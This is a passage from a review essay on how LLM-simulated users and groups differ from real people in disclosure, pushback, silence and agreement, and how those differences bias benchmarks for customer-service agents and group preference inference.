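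This matters for preference inference because an assistant in a group chat has to understand each individual. If it wrongly concludes that Maya wants a sea view and the fourth friend doesn't, an accurate average over hundreds of travellers doesn't help. And if simulated people act on their profiles differently from real people with the same profiles, a system may learn a link between profile and behaviour that exists only in the simulation.

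It's less clear how much of the mismatch comes from GPT-4o. A few sentences about how somebody wants AI to behave may not help much in predicting which of four similar chatbots they will like. More information helped: tau rose to 0.22 when the simulated users ranked the models after reading the person's own conversations. Kirk and colleagues didn't test how well a human stranger could predict the person's ranking from the same profile, which would show how much the profile can predict.

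### Negotiators with their own priorities

Negotiation studies are closer to preference benchmarks, because both sides want specific things from each other. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares 248 human role-play conversations with 250 simulated ones from each of four models. A buyer and a seller argue over a basketball jersey order and have to settle the refund, their negative reviews and an apology. Each model received a personality and an importance rating for each issue, both sampled to resemble the distributions among the human participants.

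In one simulated conversation in the paper, the buyer, played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, demands an apology and the removal of the seller's review in its second message. In its third, it adds, "I care most about clearing my reputation", which makes its top priority obvious. Kwon and colleagues don't count how often people or models make such statements, and one example isn't enough to tell how common they are. That count would be the most useful figure for a preference benchmark because it would give the share of participants who state their priority openly.

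*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same dispute, used GPT-4o to label what each negotiator was doing at each stage. Extraverted people started mostly with facts, such as what the seller had advertised, and turned to their interests, proposals and concessions later. Most of the models simulating extraverts made proposals from the start and conceded earlier, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was closer to the human pattern. A proposal shows what a negotiator wants and what they might give up for it, so the models' priorities probably became visible sooner. GPT-4o's labels were about 81% accurate on a test set, which is good enough for a broad pattern like this one.

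*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports a clearer case of explicitness in a price negotiation. Sellers played by three small OpenAI models often revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, against their instructions. The experiment also shows uniformity, as every model that played a buyer opened at $225,000, the seller's minimum. People's opening positions were close to $230,000, the middle of the range in which a deal was possible.

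Simulated negotiators are sometimes less agreeable than people. In the 2025 jersey study by Kwon and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53% of its disputes, people from 13%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from none. All four models expressed more anger than people did, but their anger varied less between conversations. Some models also acted against the priorities they were given.

### Three possible causes

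The most obvious explanation for this openness is that the preference profile is in the prompt. A language model tends to use what its prompt contains, while a person may know for years that they dislike flying without finding a reason to mention it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* has the best test of this explanation. Liu and colleagues ran the same three models with and without a detailed persona, and scored how far each simulator's pattern of personal disclosures was from the real users', with 0 meaning no difference. The persona raised this distance from 50 to 78 for GPT-4o-mini, from 58 to 92 for GPT-5.2 and from 58 to 89 for Gemma 3, although designers add personas to make simulated people more realistic.

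The prompt can't fully explain why simulated users differ from real ones. Models without a detailed persona were already far from real users, and the GPT-5 messages that Jeong and colleagues tested gave too much information at once even though GPT-5 was given only the earlier conversation.

Another likely cause is the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. Companies train assistants to be clear, complete and cooperative, and these habits may persist when the model plays somebody else. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used records of 208,021 people in psychology experiments to measure how well models predicted each person's choices before and after this training. The training made nearly every model worse at predicting them. The loss also grew across generations of Qwen, a family of open models, from an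 effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small and concern choices in experiments, not how people talk.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models each participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, but this made almost no difference to the models' predictions. This fits the poor match between individuals and their twins in *PRISM-X*.

Jeong and colleagues looked for the assistant's habits in a model's internal activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations as the user and as the assistant, and used the average difference in activations between the two roles as a direction representing "being the user". Traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative" pointed away from it, which supports the idea that the assistant's habits conflict with the user's role. But the similarities were modest, and "explicit" was one of the few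 traits that pointed towards the user. The result therefore explains simulated people's politeness better than their openness.

The remaining explanation is that simulated participants are too alike. In most benchmarks one model plays everyone, so the participants use the same vocabulary, favour the same topics and treat the same subjects as safe to discuss. Using several models may add less variety than expected, because Mehri and colleagues found that all but a few of their 24 simulators behaved alike. None of these studies separates the effect of sharing a model from the effect of assistant training, which nearly all the simulators had in common.

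### Newer simulators

GPT-4o, the model behind the *PRISM-X* twins, dates from 2024. Later models are more realistic in some respects, but not clearly in how much they reveal. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with people, Zhou and colleagues scored GPT-4o at 32 and GPT-5 at 50 for communication style, but GPT-4o at 84 and GPT-5 at 74 for the amount of information per message. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* reports a similar pattern for its two GPT models without detailed personas. GPT-5.2 matched real users' emotions and feedback much better than GPT-4o-mini did, but it wrote longer messages and matched their personal disclosures slightly less well.

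Mehri and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their simulators, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people relatively well in how they made requests and gave background information. These categories cover how explicit a request is and whether the user reveals the context gradually, so the gap in explicitness may be smaller than the older results suggest. The simulators differed more from people in style and in what each message did, such as asking or confirming.

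The idea that simulated people are easy to satisfy also needs updating. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and an AI judge decided whether it pushed back, meaning that it doubted or rejected what the chatbot had said or insisted on the user's own view.

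| Who replied | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models were run on only about 200 of the conversations, in which real users' rates were nearly the same as in the full set. Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did. Objections often show what someone wants, so these simulators could make preferences easier to infer, even though they are less agreeable than GPT-4o.

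GPT-6 Luna's objections are a less reliable guide, because they depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. In 20 conversations where the chatbot had endorsed a user's mistaken claim, Luna corrected the claim in 10, and no real user did. Another AI model read these conversations, so the exact count is uncertain.

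Many preferences rest on beliefs that can be false. If the fourth friend wants to drive because he wrongly thinks it is cheaper than flying, a simulator like Luna might point out that flying costs less, and so argue against the preference in its own profile. This problem doesn't arise when a simulated traveller simply dislikes museums, because a taste can't be false.

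## Tests of whether simulated people make a system look better

Simulated people tend to give more information than real ones, but this doesn't prove that they raise a system's score. To find out, researchers have to run the same system with both and compare the results. Few have done so, and most of those tested the system with one person at a time.

### Learning an editor's preferences

The closest test of preference inference uses a writing task rather than group conversation. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) studied software that infers an editor's preferences from their edits. GPT-4o summarised a short Wikipedia article, and an editor revised the summary to suit an assigned audience, such as young children watching television. If the software learned from the revision, the next summary should need fewer changes.

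Gröner and Chiou compared three versions of the software:

- The *baseline* ignored all earlier edits.
- *In-context learning* put up to five earlier summaries into the prompt, each with the editor's revision.
- *Rolling preferences* kept a written list of the editor's apparent preferences, such as shorter sentences, and updated it after every edit.

They scored each summary by how close in meaning it was to the editor's revision, so a summary that the editor left unchanged got the highest score.

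In the first experiment, GPT-4o also played the editors. Each version of the software went through 20 articles three times for each of four audiences. Both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edited example, then stopped improving. They had no advantage when the audience was managers and chief executives, apparently because GPT-4o's usual style was already close to the style it used when editing for that audience, which left nothing to infer.

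In the second experiment, each person edited ten summaries for either children or managers. In-context learning showed no significant gain between the first summary and the last. Rolling preferences showed a significant gain, but Gröner and Chiou distrust it because everyone in that group seemed to have just cut sentences, with little rewording. This version also took longer to load, so the more conscientious people may have given up, leaving those who made few changes. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped real editors, which contradicts the simulation.

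They attribute the difference to the simulated editors' styles, which were more extreme and more consistent than people's. Summaries revised for children averaged 157 tokens when GPT-4o edited them and 88 when people did. Their reading-ease scores were 77 and 64 respectively, where higher is easier. Fatigue also did not affect GPT-4o's edits. Software can learn the pattern from one example if an editor rewrites every text heavily in the same direction, but it has much less to learn from someone who cuts a sentence from one summary and barely changes the next.

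The evidence from people is limited, however. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished, and analysed only 30. They excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The exclusions affected the rolling-preferences group most and left the three groups with 8, 9 and 13 people. Putting the 16 back didn't change the pattern. But the in-context learning group had only 13 people, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gain.

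The two experiments also differed in more than who was editing. The researchers told people not to spend too long on each summary, and asked those writing for children to include an open question. The simulated editors writing for children got neither instruction. In the simulation, Gröner and Chiou compared the learning methods with the baseline, but with people they compared each group's first summary with its last. An unchanged summary could mean either that the software had done well or that the editor hadn't made the effort to change it. People's own ratings of how well a summary suited its audience correlated with the score at only 0.37.

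Finally, GPT-4o was both the only simulated editor and the system under test, so its own edits may have been unusually easy for it to predict. The study is therefore a reason to expect inflation, but it can't show how large the inflation would be in a conversation.

### Success with real and simulated customers

The customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues was much larger, with 451 people playing customers. The AI agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

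Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators that volunteered information and kept cooperating when the agent made errors. In a task about returning an air purifier, the GPT-4o customer answered every question in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the human customer typed fragments, couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to a different request. This explanation is plausible, but the simulators differed from people in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show which of these habits raised the success rate.

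The gap of 14 percentage points is also the largest among 31 simulators, so it isn't typical. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and, at each level, measured the absolute difference between the success rates with each simulator and with people. The average difference was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. On this measure, groups of people given the same tasks differed from one another by 8.1 points, only slightly less than GPT-4o differed from people.

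The agent did worse with four small models trained to imitate people than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues think these models struggled to follow their instructions. The models' low scores for resembling people support this, so a simulator that lowers a system's score isn't necessarily more realistic.

It is also unclear how well the success rate measures the quality of service. The benchmark checks whether the final state of the database matches an expected result. When people's conversations failed this check, they still judged the task a success 70.6% of the time. An agent can also understand a customer perfectly and then make the wrong change, so a gap in task success isn't necessarily a gap in how well the agent inferred what the customer wanted.

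### Easy tasks, hard tasks and different speakers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller gap, whose direction depended on how difficult the tasks were. They ran every shop task from the same benchmark five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. This selection set the average simulated success rate at 50.0%. The average with people in the United States was 45.2%.

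Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation overestimates performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimates it on the hardest ones. With people, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on the moderate tasks, where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, which it had failed in every simulated run.

The underestimate is less convincing than the overestimate. The hardest tasks were defined as those with a simulated success rate of zero, so people could only match or exceed that rate. Some tasks may have fallen into this group by bad luck, since an agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will still fail five runs in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Rerunning the simulations on the chosen tasks would have made the comparison fairer.

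The average gap of about 5 points is no larger than the effect of small changes to the simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to be less polite, the success rate fell to 46.7%. When they gave the customers Indian names and described them as being from Mumbai, it rose to 55.6%. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, even though the agent was the same.

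Inflation also depended on which people the simulation was meant to represent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate of 50.0% was therefore not inflated for the first group, but was about 11 points too high for the second. In a mixed group chat, a simulated test could give success rates that are accurate for some members and much too high for others.

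Some of the gap came from people not following their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% with simulators. People misunderstood the task or did only part of it. In a preference test, people could also stray from their assigned profiles, as simulated participants sometimes do, so researchers comparing the two would need to separate these lapses from the system's failures to infer preferences.

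Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models could help people identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. Their randomised study had 1,298 participants and ten scenarios. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and saw that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. They concluded that simulated interactions do not predict the problems that arise with human users.

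### Customers who lose interest

The people in the customer-service studies were paid to play a part, so someone assigned to return an air purifier couldn't decide halfway through that they didn't care about the refund. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this limit by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child, and 793 of them paid.

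In the main experiment, Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points and had Claude write the customer's next message. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?" An AI judge then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. Customers who never bought resisted the sale in 25.1% of real messages and 13.5% of simulated ones. They weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones.

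The difference was largest after a sales pitch. Chen calculated these figures for buyers and non-buyers together:

| What the agent had just done | Real customers deliberating | Simulated customers deliberating | Real customers resisting | Simulated customers resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Made a pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
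| Pressed for a decision | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |
| Answered an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 29.8% |

The figures for a pitch come from 161 of the 2,790 points in the conversations, and they describe single replies. Chen didn't let the simulated conversations continue, so the study doesn't show how many more sales an agent would appear to make.

Claude may have got the non-buyers wrong partly because it didn't know what they wanted. It had the family's details and the conversation so far, but not whether the parent was willing to pay. Chen argues that the model lacked the habit of disengaging, not information, but Claude had to guess what the real parents already knew about their own wishes. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the average came close to that of real customers, but the eventual buyers became too reluctant, as one would expect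 if Claude couldn't tell who was going to buy. A simulated participant in a preference benchmark might do better because its profile specifies what it wants.

Simulated people could make a system's inferences look better or worse. Suppose one friend in a group planning a trip doesn't want to go. A real friend might answer "busy this week" and go quiet. If the simulated friend keeps asking what the hotel costs, a tested system will probably conclude that he wants to come but is short of money. The simulated chat contains more evidence about his budget and less about his unwillingness, so it would inflate the system's score for inferring his budget and lower its score for inferring that he doesn't want to go.

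Newer simulators may also behave differently. Huang found that when a chatbot challenged something the user had said, GPT-6 Luna, simulating the user, told the chatbot it had misread the request in 21.2% of replies, compared with 5.7% for real users. Restating a request gives a system a second chance to understand it. But in 19 of 40 such replies that an AI model checked, Luna had reinterpreted the request instead, often by adding something the user had never mentioned. This would make the user's real preference harder to infer.

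### Inference from group conversations

No published study seems to have given human and simulated groups the same preference profiles and run the same inference test on both. Two studies come close, and in both it was harder to make inferences about the simulated people than about the real ones.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared simulated and human games of Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest try to vote them out. GPT-4o played all ten players in 35 simulated games, and the 28 human games came from an earlier dataset. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts and guessed which two players were the mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the simulated transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, compared with 37.8% and 40.3% for random guessing.

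Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, but the gap is small enough to be chance, because the percentages come from 111 and 87 partial transcripts of the same few games. In transcripts that ran to the fourth day of the game, the simulated mafia were easier to spot, but there were only 17 of these in total. The stronger result is that the simulated players gave little away even though they wrote roughly 29,500 words per game, compared with about 430 for people. So a simulated group can write far more than a human one without giving more away, at least when its members have a reason to hide something.

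In the other study, *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) had language models with assigned profiles write 7,823 comments in 103 discussion threads modelled on Reddit. They then had 18 models infer each commenter's attributes, such as age, income and occupation. Overall accuracy was about 10% lower than in an earlier study of real Reddit comments, and the models ranked in the same order.

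Yukhymenko and colleagues say one main reason was that real people sometimes state their age, income and location in a single post, while the simulated authors were instructed not to reveal such details explicitly. The dataset also included only attributes that a human reader could infer from the comments, so its accuracy figures leave out any that the simulated authors successfully hid.

Attributes and mafia roles aren't preferences, and neither study gave people and models the same profiles. But both suggest that simulated people aren't always easier to read than real ones. In the earlier formula for accuracy, a disclosure rule can put *e*, the share of people who state their priority openly, above or below the human level.

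### What this implies for group preferences

Inflation in group preference benchmarks is therefore inferred from related tasks, and its size is unknown. It is likely when simulated participants can talk freely, because they then tend to give more information than people do, and give it sooner. A strict rule against revealing preferences could remove or reverse the inflation. In *GroupTravelBench*, the simulated travellers mostly keep quiet until the assistant asks, then answer in full. So compared with a real group, the benchmark probably underrates an assistant that listens well but asks little, and overrates one that asks many direct questions.

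The 14-point gap in customer service isn't a usable estimate for groups, because two differences between the settings could change it in opposite directions, and nobody has measured the effect of either. A customer-service agent's job is to ask questions, while a system that reads a finished group chat has only what each person chose to say, so differences in openness could matter more. But an agent can also fail a customer-service task for reasons unrelated to understanding the customer, so the gap in inference alone might be smaller.

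The missing experiment looks feasible. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* has already given real people hidden preferences for a discussion. In each pair, one person had strong preferences and the other had flexible ones, and both got a short worldview to help them understand their position. The study used the preferences to track how the AI agent influenced the discussion, but they could also have served as an answer key. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) has something like the simulated half of the experiment. Its language models play members of four-person groups that elect a leader, and each model gets the private survey answers of a real participant.

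A researcher could give the same profiles and disclosure rules to human groups and simulated ones, then run one system on both sets of transcripts. The difference in accuracy would directly measure how much that simulator inflates that system's accuracy. This difference could still understate the inflation, because people with assigned preferences are also acting. Someone assigned a tight budget has no reason to be embarrassed about it, and may mention it more readily than a friend who really can't afford the hotel.

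## Simulated groups compared with real groups

In a group of four friends planning a trip, unlike in a two-person conversation, one can stop answering while the others carry on. A friend can also drop an objection because nobody else shares it. In either case, an assistant that reads the chat later will have little evidence of what that friend wanted. A realistic simulated group should therefore have about as many silent members and about as much unresolved disagreement as a real one.

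In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared simulated groups with real ones by using language models to replay 100 real discussions. The groups were solving a logic puzzle, so the study is about beliefs, not preferences.

### The card puzzle

The discussions come from *DeliData* (2021), in which Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos published 500 online group chats about the Wason card selection task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the group might see A, K, 4 and 7. Members decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because only those two cards could break the rule. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), a later analysis of the same chats, describes choosing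 the vowel and the even number, here A and 4, as the intuitive but wrong answer. Turning over the 4 doesn't test the rule, because the rule allows any letter behind it.

Participants answered alone, discussed the puzzle, and could then submit a new answer. Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's first answer to defend, and reminded it on every turn. The agent could see the cards and the rule, but not the correct answer or anyone else's first answer. Without an assigned answer, the models would have solved the puzzle far more often than people do, and any improvement might have come from their own skill instead of the discussion.

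On each turn, an agent could write a message or pass, and at the end it had to give a final answer. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also plays every traveller in *GroupTravelBench*. Shao replayed each group three times in chat mode and three times in reasoning mode.

### Silence and agreement

In the real groups, 20.1% of people never posted a message, and 55 of the 100 groups had at least one silent member. Only 0.2% of the agents never posted, although they were free to pass every time.

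Everyone spoke in the other 45 groups. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of these human groups, compared with 85.2% of their replays in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

The gap looks much larger across all 100 groups, where 24.0% of the human groups agreed fully, compared with 86.0% of the chat replays and 96.0% of the reasoning ones. Much of this extra gap comes from the scoring. *DeliData* tracks the last answer each person selected, so someone who picks two cards and never joins the chat keeps that first answer to the end. If the other three members then settle on a different answer, the group counts as divided. This can't happen to the agents, who all had to answer again. Other ways of counting human agreement give very different results:

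| How agreement is counted | Human groups | In full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only answers that people actually submitted at the end | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

The raw gaps are 62 points for chat mode and 72 for reasoning mode. They shrink to about 34 and 44 points whether Shao uses the submitted answers or only the 45 groups in which everyone posted. These are better estimates, but Shao adopted them after seeing the results, and the planned test used the raw figures. The 45 groups were also smaller than the rest, averaging 3.2 members compared with 4.4. With so few groups, the size of the excess is uncertain, though the 95% confidence interval for chat mode, 19 to 49 points, excludes zero.

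Shao also measured remaining disagreement by summing the squared share of members behind each final answer. A unanimous group scores 1, and a group of four with one holdout scores 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The human groups averaged 0.62 and the chat replays 0.94. This comparison covers all 100 groups, so the outdated answers of silent members exaggerate the difference.

### Other explanations for the agreement

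The simulated discussions stopped once the agents had agreed for two rounds in a row or had all passed. This could have turned a temporary agreement into a final one, so Shao ran the groups again without these rules. The rate of full agreement was 87.0% in chat mode and 100% in reasoning mode, almost the same as before.

The agents might also have agreed because the puzzle is famous and they had memorised the answer. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" but kept the logic. Agreement stayed high, at 80.0% and 98.7%. But in reasoning mode, the share of groups that agreed on the right answer fell from 84.0% to 24.7%, while the share that agreed on a wrong one rose from 12.0% to 74.0%. The agents therefore didn't need to know the right answer to agree on one, although the ordinary meanings of the words may have steered them towards the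 same cards.

The evidence from a second model family is weaker. Groups played by Qwen3-14B, a small open model, agreed fully in 65.7% of cases. Shao compares this with the raw human figure of 24.0%, a gap of about 42 points. The fairer counts give 52% to 57% for nearly the same groups, which reduces the gap to about 9 to 14 points.

Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another, so that each had to solve the puzzle alone. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so most of it had come from the conversation. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91.0%, and all the groups that still agreed had the right answer. The reasoning agents mostly agreed because each could solve the puzzle by itself. Four friends choosing a hotel can't each work out a correct answer alone, so the chat-mode result is probably the better guide to a conversation about preferences.

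### What this could mean for inferring preferences

If silence is as rare in simulated conversations about preferences, a benchmark will leave out the people who are hardest to read. Suppose that a system identifies the top priority of 80% of the members who speak, but only 30% of those who don't, by guessing from their personas. (These numbers are invented.) It scores 80% if everyone speaks. If a fifth of the members stay silent, it scores

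0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

The simulated test would then overstate accuracy by 10 points, even if the members who speak are as realistic as possible. Some benchmarks don't allow members to stay completely silent. In *GroupTravelBench*, for example, every traveller opens the chat with a message that reveals at least one preference.

Agents that change their minds too easily create a different problem, because a profile written before the conversation can go out of date. Shao reports that agents kept their assigned belief in 34.6% of final answers in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode. Some of this change was reasonable, since most of the assigned answers were wrong. But the agents improved far more than people did. The share of correct individual answers rose from 11% to 33% among people, 58% among chat agents and 85% among reasoning agents.

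Telling the agents to defend their starting answers helped somewhat, reducing the share of chat groups that agreed fully from 98.7% to 81.7%. The share was slightly higher, at 86.0%, when the agents were reminded of their answer on every turn.

If simulated participants gave up their preferences this easily to agree with others, scoring a system against their original profiles would underestimate its accuracy, because the system would lose points for correctly reading the chat.

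The error could be in the opposite direction in benchmarks that revise the preference tables after a compromise. A system could take the shortcut of assuming that everyone wants whatever the group chose. If preferences behaved like the puzzle answers, this assumption would be right about every member in 85% of the simulated groups but only 51% of the human ones.

### Questions without a right answer

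The puzzle result may not carry over to preferences. In Shao's supplement, a replay of a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring had simulated participants who held on to their differences longer than the real ones did.

The class had 20 participants in five groups. Eight had job-hunting experience and twelve didn't, and the two sets of people started with different opinions. Shao measured the gap between their average ratings on five survey questions. It fell from 2.59 before they read about the subject to 0.60 after the discussion. In two versions of the replay, the simulated participants narrowed the gap by only about a third as much as the real ones did. In a third version, which reminded them of their starting opinions on every turn, they narrowed it by 64% as much.

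Part of this shortfall reflects an uneven comparison, because the agents took over after the reading, when people's opinions had already begun to shift. But when Shao measured both from that point, the agents in the first two versions did even worse, closing only 24% as much of the distance as people did. The larger problem is that the study had only five groups and ran each version once. Its measure is also different, since it tracks the distance between two kinds of people across the class, not whether each group agreed. A locally run open model handled the participants' texts, which may also explain some of the reversal.

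*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of opinions, also found too much agreement in simulated groups. It kept data from 2,788 participants recruited in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified". Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and gave their reasons. They then posted short public messages, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and rated the statement again. Seven language models simulated the same people, using their demographic details, first ratings and reasons. Without extra training, the simulated groups' opinions converged more strongly than those of the human groups.

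This is better evidence than five classroom groups, so simulated groups probably agree too much about opinions as well as puzzles. But the participants never had to choose anything together, so it doesn't test preferences in a shared decision. Friends planning a trip must eventually book one hotel, which gives them a reason to compromise. *DEBATE* also can't show whether simulated people stay silent too rarely, because Chuang and colleagues kept only groups in which every member contributed at every stage.

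### Electing a leader

*To Mask or to Mirror* compares human and simulated choices of a leader, using data from 748 people in 187 groups of four. The groups discussed a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. Each member then rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10, and the group chose between the two most willing members by vote. The leader's score on the exercise determined everyone's reward.

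The simulated members read the real group's transcript, then rated themselves and voted, rather than holding their own discussion. The researchers had tried generating discussions, but these took directions that never occurred in the human ones. Any benchmark that relies on generated group chats could have the same problem, although the paper doesn't measure how much the generated and human discussions differed.

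When group members could see one another's names and chosen avatars, Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same leader as the people did 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Groups played by Claude Haiku 3.5 matched people less often because they chose better leaders. Their leaders scored on average 2% below the best member of the group, while the leaders of the human groups scored 14.5% below. Both models were their companies' newest publicly available small models in April 2025.

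The match with human choices disappeared when the researchers removed the personas, even though the models still had the full human discussion. The researchers conclude that the models relied more on identity than on the conversation. A system that infers preferences could make the same mistake, for example by assuming that a graduate student must care about cost and overlooking what he says about the hotel.

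The dataset could also be used to test inference directly, because the researchers know each person's survey answers, exercise score, vote and willingness to lead. Willingness to lead is a real preference, and a system could try to estimate it from the chat.

### Human conversations with known private facts

Several other experiments have recorded human group chats along with private information about each member. They were mostly designed to study whether an AI facilitator helps groups, but their records could also be used to test whether a system infers such information as accurately for real people as for simulated ones.

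In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, every member saw four facts shared with the whole group and two that nobody else saw. These briefings made each member favour a different candidate. The researchers know every private fact, each person's choice before the chat and each person's final choice, made individually. A system could try to infer from the transcript which candidate each person first preferred.

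The 46 groups without a facilitator are the most useful for comparison with simulated groups, because a facilitator changes what people reveal. All three members chose the correct candidate in 32.6% of these groups, compared with 56.5% of the groups with an AI facilitator. The members of each unassisted group together held six private facts about the correct candidate, but disclosed only 1.7 on average. Simulated participants who shared most of their private facts would be much more open than these people, who were each offered a $1.50 bonus for the right choice.

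*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a larger experiment of this kind, in which 281 five-person groups chose a city to host a sporting event. The researchers know which facts each person received. Every member contributed at least one new fact in only 39% of the groups without help, compared with 61% of those with GPT-4o as a facilitator. So even when everyone speaks, some members often add nothing new.

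The data are public but less suitable for testing preference inference. Every briefing made the same city look best, so a system could guess that city for everyone and usually be right. Alsobay and colleagues also asked members afterwards what the group had decided, not which city each member preferred.

In both experiments, preferences follow from the information participants are assigned. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded preferences that people brought with them. In it, 879 people, in groups of three, helped divide $7,200 among real charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget between three charities, discussed it for five minutes, and privately split it again. The two splits record how much each person favoured each charity before and after the discussion. In the larger of the paper's two studies,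 each of the 225 groups had one round without a facilitator.

The first split is a good answer key because it reflects what people wanted before anyone could influence them. The second is harder to interpret because Parisi and colleagues gave more weight to groups whose members agreed. Someone who hadn't changed their mind might still have moved towards the others to increase the group's influence on the donations.

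The most varied of these collections comes from GUIDE, a project to develop an AI facilitator that works across different kinds of task. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, collected 432 conversations from 144 three-person teams, each of which did three tasks. Before each task, the members answered private questions:

- For a discussion of a policy, such as live facial recognition by the police, they rated their support from 1 to 5.
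- For a choice between three charities, they named their favourite and said how strongly they felt about it.
- For a negotiation over up to $10, they gave the amount they wanted and the point at which they would walk away.

Everyone in the negotiation could see how much money each possible alliance would receive, so only each person's target and walk-away point were private. In simulated negotiations, the table of payoffs is hidden.

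One negotiation shows why such records are useful. All three members said they were happy with a three-way split, but the rules allowed only whole dollars, so they couldn't share the $10 equally. One member then offered to take $2 and give the others $4 each. A reader can't tell from the chat alone whether this person cared little about the money or was giving up something they wanted. Their private target would help answer that.

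The same people did all three tasks, so researchers could also check whether someone who hints at their preferences in one conversation does so in the next. The main drawback is that an AI facilitator took part in every conversation. It sent about five messages for every 22 from the participants, and its questions may have led people to reveal preferences they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

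The teams in GUIDE also agreed far more often than the puzzle groups. Of the teams with expert-designed facilitators, 88.2% chose a charity unanimously. Simulated groups can't exceed that rate by much, so the excess agreement in Shao's replay probably depends on how much reason the human groups have to agree.

Silence also varies between human groups. Córdova and colleagues dropped four groups because a member sent no messages, and another 42 because someone didn't cast a final vote. Alsobay and colleagues dropped 36 of 317 groups for all reasons combined, including silence, so at most 11% of their groups had a silent member, compared with 55% of the puzzle groups. A fifth of members staying silent may be unusually high for a paid online task. But because both experiments removed groups with silent members, their published results can't show how well a system would infer what the silent members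 wanted.

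## Ways to reduce or correct the error

### Stricter rules and varied styles

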